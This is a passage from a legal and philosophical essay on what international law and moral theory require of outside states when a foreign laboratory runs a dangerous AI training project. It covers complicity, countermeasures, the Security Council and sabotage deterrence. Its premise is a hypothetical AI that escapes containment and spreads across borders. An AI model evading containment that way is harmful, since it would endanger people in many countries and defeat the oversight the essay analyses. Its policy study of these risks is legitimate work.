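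A claimant might try to avoid this problem by relying on obligations erga omnes. In its Palestine opinion, the Court based outside states' duties on the "character and importance" of the rights involved, and stressed that Israel had violated obligations erga omnes. A year later, in its climate opinion, the Court gave the same status to the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. The claimant could argue that outside states must therefore also act against violations of that duty. But in the climate opinion the Court treated erga omnes status only as giving states a right to complain, and a state that chooses not to complain breaks no rule the Court mentioned. The claimant would also have to extend the environmental duty to AI.

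### Helping another state break the law

Article 16, on complicity, is much narrower than the duty to prevent genocide, but it does not depend on a special treaty. The Court accepted it as customary law in 2007. Article 16 sets three conditions. The assisting state must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful. Its help must be intended to facilitate the act and must contribute significantly to it, though the help need not be essential. The act must also be one that would be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. Lawyers disagree about how much intent the second condition requires, because the article refers only to knowledge while the Commission's commentary refers to intent.

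The state supplying the machinery meets the first condition once it learns about the tests and the host government's decision to ignore them. It probably meets the last one too, since any customary duty to prevent harm binds it as well as the host. The second condition is the problem, because better chips help the laboratory train a model but don't help the host government fail to supervise it.

The charge would be stronger if the host government took part in the project, for example by ordering the training run, directing the laboratory's staff or putting its own agency in charge. The training could then be the state's own act, and foreign equipment could contribute to it directly. This is realistic, because a sizeable minority of AI computing is not in private hands.

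The timing of the help also matters. The machinery state would not become complicit through machines that its firm sold before anyone knew about the danger. It could become complicit through later decisions, such as licensing the export of new machines or permitting engineers to service the old ones, provided the government made those decisions and not just the firm.

A successful claim under Article 16 would require a state to stop helping, but not to stop the run. The state would also be responsible only for its own contribution to the harm. Suing the machinery state alone would be difficult, because the claimant would need a finding that the host state had broken the law. The ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction in the dispute.

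Article 16 therefore gives a supplier state a reason to check its exports. Before licensing equipment for a government-run AI programme, the state should ask what the equipment is for and whether the programme complies with the host's international obligations. A state that doesn't know the answers may be legally protected, since Article 16 imposes no general duty to investigate, but it loses that protection once its licensing office receives credible warnings.

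### Ensuring that others respect a treaty

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. They share a first article, in which each party undertakes "to respect and to ensure respect for" the convention in all circumstances. This clearly requires a government to ensure respect by its own army and people, but it is disputed whether the government must also make other governments comply.

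In its 2016 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, said that parties have two external duties. They must not encourage or assist violations by others, and they must do what they reasonably can to prevent or end them. More influential states must do more, as with the duty to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice has supported an external duty since its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel built in the West Bank. In its 2024 opinion, it said that all parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure Israel's compliance.

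The United States rejected the Red Cross's interpretation in 2016. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts, two American specialists in the law of war, argued in *Common Article 1 and the Duty to "Ensure Respect"* (2020) that the drafters had in mind each party's own forces and population. In 2004 Pieter Kooijmans, one of the Court's judges, complained that the Court had not explained where it found an obligation for states outside the conflict.

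Nicaragua tested the external duty in a case against Germany, one of four new disputes between states listed in the ICJ's *Annual Report of the International Court of Justice* (2024). Nicaragua objected to German support for Israel during the war in Gaza, including arms exports. In April 2024 the Court declined to order emergency measures against Germany. But it reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict, because the recipients might use them to violate the conventions.

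The article does not apply to AI outside armed conflict. A country could invoke it if a belligerent used an AI system to attack civilians, but not because a company trained the system recklessly in peacetime. Its wording is useful as a model for a future treaty, in which states that agreed on safety rules for frontier AI could also promise to ensure that other parties respect them. The long dispute over the Geneva text is a good reason to state explicitly that this promise covers other governments and to list the minimum each party must do.

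### The duty to cooperate

In its climate opinion, the ICJ called cooperation "a pressing need and a legal obligation". It held that customary international law obliges all states to cooperate to protect the environment, and that more capable states must do more. It linked this obligation to the duty to prevent harm, because states acting separately may achieve little.

The Court said that states do not have to conclude a treaty to cooperate, but they must make sustained, good-faith efforts to agree on some form of collective action. They have some choice of means, but they cannot present whatever they do as a voluntary contribution that nobody else may scrutinise. They must also share technical knowledge and consider whether existing arrangements still work and whether the problem calls for new treaty obligations.

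This model would suit AI well because it applies before anyone has broken the law and before any disaster. It would apply to the host state as well as to outside states. A host government that refused to discuss a dangerous training run, or held talks with no intention of changing anything, could be in breach even without proof that its laboratory had caused harm.

The customary rule, though, concerns the environment. The best argument for extending it to AI comes from the ICJ's remarks on rising seas. The Court cited Article 1 of the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural or humanitarian problems. It said that because rising seas cause all these kinds of problems, states must work together to deal with them. A runaway AI system that shut down hospitals and banks in many countries would also cause economic and humanitarian problems, even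 if it did not harm the environment.

The argument is reasonable but far from secure. Article 1 sets out the purposes of the United Nations, and governments would resist reading it as a duty to cooperate on every problem that crosses a border. The Court had also just found a customary duty to cooperate on the environment, and it was dealing with an effect of climate change, on which states have been negotiating for decades. It did not need to decide how far any Charter duty to cooperate extends beyond that field.

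If the duty covers AI, it requires outside states to take part in talks, exchange what they know about the risk and consider proposals seriously, but not to impose sanctions or withhold equipment. A government that cut off chip exports without first trying to talk might find it harder to show that it had cooperated in good faith.

### The moral case for rescue

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains the best-known argument that outsiders must help. Singer wrote it while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medicine. He argued that if he walked past a child drowning in a shallow pond, he ought to wade in and save the child, even though it would ruin his clothes. From this he drew the general principle that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. He also thought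 that distance makes no moral difference and that people are not excused because others could help too.

If this principle applies to governments, the machinery state and the market state should probably act. Losing exports or having poorer software would be serious, but not comparable to mass death. Even the small state should publish what it knows, if that might help and the likely retaliation is bearable.

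The comparison with the pond has two weaknesses. The first is that a passer-by can see that the child is drowning, whereas the training run may be harmless. Singer's principle can allow for this by weighting the harm by its probability. A one per cent chance of ten million deaths is an expected 100,000 deaths, which would justify a great deal of lost trade. But the figures for AI would be guesses, and a government that exaggerated them could justify almost any interference. The second weakness is that delay may also harm people if the system would have helped to find new medicines.

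The other weakness is that Singer's passer-by ruins his own clothes, while a government spends its citizens' money and is supposed to put their interests first. This matters less for AI than for famine relief. If an escaped system could cross borders, it would also endanger the outside states' own citizens, so their governments would not have to choose between their people and strangers, though they would still be tempted to wait for others to pay for preventing the harm.

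### Who must act when many could

A familiar objection is that when a duty falls on everyone, in practice no one performs it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer made this point about humanitarian intervention, writing that somebody ought to stop a massacre but no particular state has the duty to do so. Individuals behave similarly in emergencies. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Governments differ from students in a laboratory, but they can also wait for one another to act.

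Philosophers have replied by looking for ways to assign the duty. David Miller calls the duty to put a bad situation right *remedial responsibility*. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) he argued that it falls on those connected to the situation in morally relevant ways. They may have caused it, be to blame for it, be able to put it right, or belong to the same community as the victims. He later added those who benefit from it. If different people are connected in different ways, someone has to judge which connections are strongest, and Miller offered no formula for this.

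Blame falls first on the laboratory and the host government. Among the outsiders, the machinery state has the most links, because its equipment made the chips possible, its firm profited and it can restrict future supplies. The market state benefits from the laboratory's products and can put pressure on its revenue. The small state is connected mainly because its people share the danger. Miller's theory can therefore be used to identify who should act, whereas under Singer's principle many states are potential rescuers. The machinery state could fairly object, though, that selling ordinary industrial equipment is a weak reason for blame.

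In *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), James Pattison argued that the duty to intervene belongs to whichever state or organisation could do so most legitimately, and that legitimacy depends mainly, though not only, on the likelihood of success. If that state or organisation does nothing, the duty passes to the next most suitable one. Pattison was writing about military force, but the method also works for trade restrictions and diplomacy. It makes waiting harder to excuse, because the duty always falls on a particular actor. Its drawback is that the same capable states would have to act every time, unless others shared the burden.

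Kok-Chor Tan, in *The Duty to Protect* (2006), accepts that a duty without an assigned holder is incomplete, and argues that states should therefore create an institution that can assign it. Even before an emergency, each state then has the definite task of helping to set up and support that institution. For AI, the institution could receive warnings about dangerous runs and decide which members should respond. But states would need to agree on it before a dangerous run, and those that host frontier laboratories might refuse to join. The UN's *responsibility to protect*, a 2005 commitment on genocide and other mass atrocities, shows how loose such promises can be. Serena Forlati, writing on genocide prevention, noted that it is not always clear how far such commitments have become binding law.

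All these schemes leave open what happens if the chosen state refuses. Singer considered the argument that he need give only £5 to famine relief, because £5 from everyone in his position would be enough. He answered that this would follow only if everyone actually gave it. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued instead that nobody has to sacrifice more because others fail to do their part. Miller also denies that justice requires people to do the share that others leave undone, although he accepts that doing so may be admirable.

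The strict limit seems wrong in an emergency. If two children are drowning and one of the two adults present walks away, few people would say that the other may leave after saving one child. Anja Karnein argued along these lines in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that unfairness among the rescuers does not reduce what they owe to the victims. A state that did more than its share could still demand repayment afterwards from those that did less. This seems the better view where the alternative is a catastrophe and the extra burden is bearable. It is less persuasive if a state would have to do other countries' share year after year.

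### What each model would ask of the three states

The table assumes that the outside states want to stop this run, not just later ones, and that no trade agreement prevents the market state from blocking the laboratory's services.

| Basis of the duty | Machinery state | Market state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, as for genocide (a proposal) | Second: threaten to halt future supplies | First: threaten to shut out the laboratory | Third: protest and raise the matter at the UN |
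| Article 41 (a proposal) | First: stop supplies that sustain the breach | Second: stop purchases that sustain it | Third: join collective measures |
| Article 16 (current law, but narrow) | First: stop aiding a government-run project | Second: stop any state funding for such a project | Nothing, unless it gives aid |
| Ensuring respect (a proposal) | Second, as for genocide | First, as for genocide | Third, as for genocide |
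| Cooperation (arguable for AI) | Joint first: negotiate and share expertise | Joint first: negotiate and share expertise | Third: negotiate and share what it knows |
| Miller's connections (moral) | First | Second | Third |
| Pattison's effectiveness (moral) | Second | First | Third |

A trade agreement could reverse the result in the first row, because the ICJ measured influence by legal as well as practical criteria. If the market state had promised to admit the laboratory's services, it might only be able to protest, while the machinery state would still be free to stop its exports. The machinery state would then have the heavier duty, even though its embargo would take longer to work.

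The small state ranks last or joint last under every model, but under most of them it still has some duty to act. It might share the test results with the other two states and propose that they jointly demand a delay. The machinery state could then threaten to stop future deliveries, while the market state threatened to suspend its contracts. If the market state refused, Murphy would let the machinery state do only its original share. Karnein would expect the machinery state to do more, perhaps by also stopping its engineers from servicing the machines already in use, and to bill the market state for part of the expense.

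## The view that outside states may act but need not

Most of the rules that let a state respond to danger abroad use the word "may". Under the UN Charter, any member may bring a threatening situation before the Security Council, the Council may impose sanctions, and the General Assembly may ask the ICJ for an opinion. Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility lets a state that has suffered no harm complain of certain breaches, but does not oblige it to. On this view, each government is free to decide whether to use the options the law gives it.

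One practical argument for leaving the choice open is that the effects of acting are hard to predict. A government that learns of failed containment tests abroad can't be sure whether a protest would make the laboratory more careful or just more secretive. An embargo might delay the training run, or it might only provoke retaliation. A government with a free choice can look for allies first, or keep quiet to protect the source of its information. The same freedom also lets it keep quiet for fear of losing exports, without having to justify that decision in court.

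### Protest and retorsion

A protest needs no legal justification, but it can have legal effects. It shows that the protesting state has not accepted the other side's conduct, and the other side will find it hard to claim ignorance later. A state may also need to protest before it can sue. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament. The ICJ dismissed the cases two years later because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to those governments before it sued.

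The Gambia was more careful when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. By its own account, as summarised by the International Court of Justice (2022), it sent Myanmar a diplomatic note in October 2019, a month before it sued. In the note, it said that the two countries were in dispute over the Genocide Convention and asked Myanmar to comply. In the four-state example, the small state could send the host government a similar note. The note should name the training run, describe the failed tests and identify the duty at stake, because a general speech about the dangers of AI might not be enough.

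Retorsion puts more pressure on the host. The main precedent is Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the ICJ decided in 1986. The United States had ended economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and then stopped nearly all trade. The Court held that these measures did not violate the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs, since a state may end trade relations when it likes unless a treaty or some other specific obligation prevents it. The two countries had signed such a treaty in 1956, and the embargo violated it.

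Most governments, including those of the United States and China, are also bound as WTO members by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which generally prohibits export bans and quotas. The machinery state's embargo would therefore have to fall under an exception. One exception covers essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A private laboratory's careless experiment isn't obviously such an emergency. The machinery state might have a stronger case under the exception for measures necessary to protect human life, though it would have to show that the embargo reduces the danger.

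Supplier states restrict exports despite this uncertainty. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for more of the chip-making machines built by the Dutch company ASML, citing national security. China had challenged similar American controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. A government willing to defend its controls in this way can keep an embargo in place for years. The bigger problem for AI is still the delay before an embargo affects the laboratory.

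### Complaints by states that have suffered no harm

The right of non-injured states to complain matters most before a disaster, when a complaint could still prevent the harm but probably no outside state counts as injured.

The ICJ used to be hostile to such complaints. Ethiopia and Liberia asked it to rule on South Africa's administration of what is now Namibia, including its policy of apartheid. In 1966 the judges split evenly, and the president used his casting vote to reject the claim on the ground that the two countries had no legal interest of their own.

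Four years later the Court changed direction in a dispute over *Barcelona Traction*, a bankrupt electricity company. It said that some obligations, known as obligations erga omnes, concern all states, so every state has a legal interest in protecting the rights involved. Its examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. The remark did not help Belgium, which had sued on behalf of the company's shareholders and lost.

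Belgium was more successful against Senegal. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture, was living in Senegal, which had neither put him on trial nor sent him to Belgium. In 2012 the ICJ held that any party to the Convention against Torture could demand that another party comply, without showing a special interest. Lawyers use the term *erga omnes partes* for obligations that a state owes to all the other parties to a treaty. The Court ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him, and a special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

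The Gambia relied on the same reasoning. Myanmar (2021) objected that the Genocide Convention did not allow lawsuits in the public interest, and that a non-injured party could in any case act only after a specially affected one. The most obvious specially affected party was Bangladesh, which had taken in hundreds of thousands of Rohingya. In July 2022 the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments, holding that the victims' nationality was irrelevant and that Bangladesh's position did not affect the right of the other parties to sue.

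The Gambia had political and financial backing from the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim countries. Myanmar argued that The Gambia was a proxy for the organisation, which could not have sued in its own name. The Court replied that outside support did not change who the applicant was, and that a state's motives for suing did not matter. A small state that wanted to challenge a training run could therefore have richer governments pay its legal fees.

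On 19 November 2026 the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the Court had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission had admitted in 2001 that the part of Article 48 allowing such requests went somewhat beyond existing law, and states had hardly ever relied on it since. Myanmar must report within two years on the steps it has taken to restore the victims' position, and propose compensation where these fall short, as reported in the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026).

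The climate opinion of 2025 sets out the limits of such claims. Under the United Nations text, a non-injured state may demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach and promise not to repeat it. It may also claim reparation on behalf of the injured state or the people the obligation protects, but not for itself. The small state could therefore ask a court to order proper supervision of the laboratory. It might not get an order to cancel the run, because the breach would be the lack of supervision.

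The claimant must still show that the host owes its duty to everyone. In the climate opinion, the Court reasoned that all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. AI doesn't fit that reasoning well, since data centres stand on national territory and the computers an escaped system might attack have owners. The right to life may be a better basis. In 2004 the Human Rights Committee said that every party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a legal interest in the other parties' compliance. It added that governments should not regard another party's reminder to comply as an unfriendly act.

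### Finding a court

A right to complain does not guarantee that any court can hear the complaint. In 1995 the ICJ refused to decide Portugal's challenge to Australia's treaty with Indonesia over the seabed off East Timor. The Court accepted that the Timorese people's right to self-determination was an erga omnes right, but it would have had to judge Indonesia's conduct, and Indonesia had not consented to its jurisdiction.

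The two main host states have not consented to the ICJ's jurisdiction either. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, during its dispute with Nicaragua, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. A claimant would need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute, as Article IX of the Genocide Convention does for genocide. No such treaty covers dangerous AI development. Even the Genocide Convention would be little help, because both countries rejected Article IX when they joined.

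If an AI case did reach the ICJ, it would probably be slow. Seven years passed between The Gambia's application and the judgment, far longer than any training run. But the Court can issue provisional measures, binding orders that protect the parties' rights while a case continues. It ordered these unanimously in January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia sued (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026). An outside state would want a similar order against a training run. The state subject to the order might not comply, though. The Court later found that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence as ordered.

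Proof would also be difficult. For genocide, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence. For the separate duty to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty suited to the seriousness of the claim, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). A claim about poor supervision of a laboratory would be closer to the second type, but the best evidence would be in the host state. The judgment helps claimants with this problem. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the judges drew inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the information or had kept investigators out. A host government that refused to release containment tests might face similar inferences, although the claimant would still have to prove its case.

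Another route is the procedure for complaints between states under the civil and political rights covenant. The United States and about 50 other countries have accepted this procedure, including two supplier states, the Netherlands and South Korea. The complaining state first writes to the other government, which has three months to answer. If the two states have not settled the matter within six months, either may take it to the Human Rights Committee, which has another year to report. No state is known to have used this procedure. The first complaints between states under any UN human rights treaty came in 2018, when Qatar filed two and Palestine filed one under the convention on racial discrimination.

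Governments avoid these complaints partly because they don't want to invite complaints about themselves. No state has used the option since the covenant entered into force in 1976, so it is unlikely to worry a host state. This weakens the view that an option to act is enough without a duty.

### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion is the most realistic way for outside states to get the ICJ to consider AI, because the General Assembly can request one without the consent of the states most concerned. Vanuatu's campaign on climate change shows how a small country can get the Assembly to make such a request.

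The idea for the request came from law students at the University of the South Pacific in 2019. Palau had tried to organise a similar request several years earlier but failed to gather enough support. Vanuatu's government took up the students' proposal in September 2021 and formed a group of 18 countries from several continents to draft the question. The Assembly adopted the request without a vote on 29 March 2023, as resolution 77/276, with more than 130 governments as co-sponsors.

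The Court then invited written submissions and received 91 statements and 62 comments, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). In December 2024 it heard 96 states and 11 international organisations over two weeks. It delivered its opinion in July 2025, almost 28 months after the Assembly's request. All the judges agreed, which had happened in only four earlier advisory opinions, according to the American Society of International Law.

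A similar campaign on AI would not need consensus. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. Most of the nuclear powers opposed the request. The United States and China could campaign against a question about AI, but each has only one vote in the Assembly and no veto.

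The wording of the question would be crucial. Vanuatu asked what obligations states have and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm, without asking the Court to judge any country. Its resolution also listed the treaties and principles that the judges should consider. Governments could similarly ask what international law requires of a state whose companies develop AI systems that might cause catastrophic harm abroad. They could also ask about the duties of states that supply the equipment, which might settle some uncertainty about complicity.

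The ICJ might give an answer that the sponsors do not like. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the Court said that using such weapons would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split evenly on this, and the president's casting vote settled the wording. If the Court said that no existing rule specifically restricts AI training, host governments would quote that sentence for years.

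The lack of agreed evidence on AI risk makes this more likely. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its reports might eventually serve as the agreed evidence for an opinion on AI, as the climate panel's reports did for the 2025 opinion. States that want a strong opinion could reasonably spend a year or two building up this evidence before asking for one.

An opinion would also not bind the host state. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) argues that the climate opinion still matters because governments will quote it in negotiations and claimants will use it in national courts. But the paper also warns that countries worried about legal risk may avoid ambitious commitments. Host governments could likewise avoid announcing strict AI safety standards if they feared those standards would later count as evidence against them.

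### Countermeasures by an injured state

If the market state counts as injured, it might suspend an agreement that guarantees the laboratory access to customers there, as a countermeasure. The suspension would be unlawful if the host had not actually failed in its duties, even if the market state honestly believed it had. This is a serious risk with AI, because a government may have seen only part of the test results and may not know what the host has done about them.

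Before it acts, the market state must ask the host to comply, announce its plans and offer to negotiate. It can skip the last two steps if it urgently needs to protect its rights, as it could plausibly argue if the run were due to begin within days. It must stop once the host complies. It must also suspend its measures if the breach has ended and a court that can make binding orders is considering the dispute.

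The response must be proportionate to the injury and to the importance of the rights involved. In 1978 France prevented the American airline Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted this as roughly proportionate, although it might have cost the French more than the original dispute cost the Americans. The ICJ was stricter with Czechoslovakia, which diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own side after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the river. In 1997 the Court held that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

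This test is harder to apply to a harm that has not happened yet. The market state could point to the scale of the possible disaster, while the host could reply that the only actual injury is a missing risk assessment. A short suspension of some contracts would probably pass, but a complete trade ban might not.

As far as possible, a countermeasure must also allow the two states to resume their normal obligations later. A government can lift a software ban within a day, but it could not easily undo the destruction of a laboratory's equipment, and countermeasures may not involve force in any case. They must not infringe fundamental human rights either, so the market state could not suddenly cut off a service its hospitals rely on without arranging a replacement.

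### Countermeasures by third parties

If the market state did not count as injured, Article 54 would leave unclear whether it could take countermeasures. A 2000 draft would have let non-injured states take them for breaches of obligations erga omnes, but governments disagreed. The final article preserves those states' right to take "lawful measures" without specifying whether these include countermeasures. In its commentary, the International Law Commission called state practice on the subject "limited and rather embryonic".

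Outside states have acted over abuses in other countries before. In 1986 the United States immediately suspended landing rights for South African airlines because of apartheid, although the two countries' aviation treaty required notice. In 1998 the United Kingdom banned flights by the Yugoslav national airline over the repression in Kosovo, also without the required notice. The British government said that Yugoslavia had lost the right to insist on the treaty's terms because of President Slobodan Milošević's conduct.

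State practice has grown since then. In *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* (2017), the lawyer Martin Dawidowicz collected many more cases and concluded that the law now permits such measures. The largest recent example came in 2022, when Western governments blocked about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Those governments have not agreed on a legal justification. Some lawyers defend the freeze as a third-party countermeasure, while others say it needs no such defence because a central bank's immunity protects it from foreign courts, not from government sanctions.

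States' official statements about cyber operations also differ. Estonia said in 2019 that states could take countermeasures to support a victim of a cyberattack, and Ireland accepted third-party countermeasures in limited circumstances in 2023. France rejected collective countermeasures in 2019, and Canada said in 2022 that it had not seen enough state practice to conclude that the law allows them.

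The ICJ has not decided whether a non-injured state may take countermeasures. Kress (2022), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, pointed out that the issue did not arise in the Rohingya case. A non-injured state's right to sue does not imply a right to break its own obligations through countermeasures. Judges decide a lawsuit, but a government that takes countermeasures judges the matter itself, and powerful governments can enforce their judgment in more ways than weak ones.

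To justify acting on dangerous AI development, a third party would have to show that the duty to prevent harm covers AI, that the host owes this duty to all states, that the host has already broken it, and that the law permits a third party to respond. All four points are disputed. A new treaty could solve part of this problem. Under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility, every party to a treaty counts as injured if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission's example was disarmament. If states promised one another not to exceed agreed limits on AI, each might be able to respond to a violation as an injured state.

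### Acting out of necessity

The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation in order to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". Unlike a countermeasure, it does not require another state to have broken the law first. But breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect the interest, and must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed or of the international community.

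In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and spilled oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining cargo. The International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity and noted that nobody had protested.

Hungary invoked necessity to justify abandoning the Danube dams. The ICJ said in 1997 that a distant danger can count as imminent, but only if the harm is certain and inevitable. It found that the environmental damage Hungary feared was too uncertain and that Hungary could have reduced it by other means. The same uncertainty would defeat most necessity claims about a future AI system, since even people who worry about catastrophe rarely call it certain.

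A plea of necessity would be more useful once a system had escaped. If the system was spreading through foreign networks, the market state might cut data connections that a telecommunications treaty required it to keep open, and it would have a good argument for doing so if no gentler measure worked. Before the training run, the state could probably negotiate or protest, so it would struggle to prove that breaking a treaty was its only option.

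### The Security Council

The Security Council can authorise measures that individual states could not lawfully take, but it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force if sanctions would not be enough. An order to impose sanctions overrides conflicting trade agreements, so it would solve the market state's legal problem.

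The Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat. In 2014 it said the Ebola epidemic in West Africa threatened international peace and security, although it was not an armed conflict. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. A resolution on AI could similarly require governments to supervise laboratories that develop systems above some level of capability.

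A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either can block measures against its own laboratories. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions.

The Council can discuss AI despite the veto, as it did at a briefing in September 2026, because members set the agenda by procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply. If a host state vetoed a resolution, a rule the General Assembly adopted in 2022 would require it to meet within ten working days to debate the veto. The Assembly could then recommend sanctions but not order them.

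The Security Council is more likely to act when its permanent members agree. They might jointly restrict a training project in a country that has no veto, or adopt general rules that the two leading host states already follow. Either step would reduce some dangers but leave most frontier development to the governments that already supervise it.

### Force and the Osirak precedent

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Apart from Security Council authorisation, the main exception is self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read this to mean that an attack must have begun, while others also allow a state to respond to one that is about to happen.

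The broader reading goes back to a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that supplied rebels in Canada. British forces crossed into the United States in 1837 and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a few months does not meet that test. It is also hard to describe the run as an armed attack if the laboratory is careless but does not intend to hurt anyone.

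The Security Council considered an Israeli preventive strike in 1981. On 7 June Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Israel said that Iraq would have used the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel, and that it had to act before the reactor began operating. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had access to the site.

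The Council unanimously condemned the strike on 19 June as a clear violation of the Charter and said Iraq should receive appropriate redress. The United States voted for the resolution after making sure it contained no sanctions. The reaction counts against preventive strikes on AI laboratories, since Israel at least faced a hostile government and a specific kind of weapon.

Defenders of the strike say it delayed Iraq's efforts to obtain plutonium. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it pushed Iraq into a secret and much more determined weapons programme. An attack on one data centre could have a similar result if the host government responded by moving the work to a military site where outsiders could see even less.

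More recent reactions have been less united. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined days later. Many governments condemned the attacks, but the leaders of the Group of Seven rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. This suggests that some powerful states have become more tolerant of preventive force, but it does not show that the law has changed, because a new rule would need much wider acceptance.

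Sabotage through computer networks can be unlawful even without a physical attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* classifies a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. A smaller operation might still violate the host state's sovereignty or the ban on intervention. An injured state could try to justify such an operation as a countermeasure, but it would have to meet all the usual conditions, and secret sabotage is hard to reconcile with a duty to give notice and offer talks.

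### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a strategic argument for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They claim that states will deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

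Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that the first state to control a sufficiently powerful AI system could overpower its rivals, while a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. Because AI projects are large and vulnerable, each state would expect its rivals to succeed and would hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe the major powers are already in this situation, and they suggest clearer communication and inspections to make it more stable.

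Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison works. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether threats of sabotage would make the competition safer. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that rivals could not easily see how close a project was to a dangerous result, or be confident that an attack would stop it for long. A nuclear launch is much easier to recognise than a rapid advance inside a company. States might strike too early on poor information, or notice the advance too late.

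Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear limits and that the alternatives look worse. They are right that nuclear deterrence has always involved some ambiguity. But nuclear powers have forces that can retaliate after a first strike, so they have less reason to hurry. A state that feared sabotage of its only large AI project might speed up or hide the work, and either would make supervision harder.

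The argument is a prediction about how states will behave and provides no legal basis for attacks. In its nuclear weapons opinion, the ICJ said that a threat to use force is unlawful if the use itself would be unlawful. A government that threatened to bomb a foreign data centre because of a training run would therefore probably violate the Charter just by making the threat, unless the attack would qualify as self-defence or the Security Council had authorised it.

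Deterrence of this kind is also available mainly to the great powers, which are themselves the leading host states. The small state in the example has no credible way to sabotage the laboratory, and it could suffer if a struggle between two hosts damaged shared networks or turned into a war. The machinery state can make a safer threat by announcing in advance which test results would make it stop deliveries. It can carry out that threat without force if a trade exception covers the embargo.

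## The view that the duty has to be created by agreement

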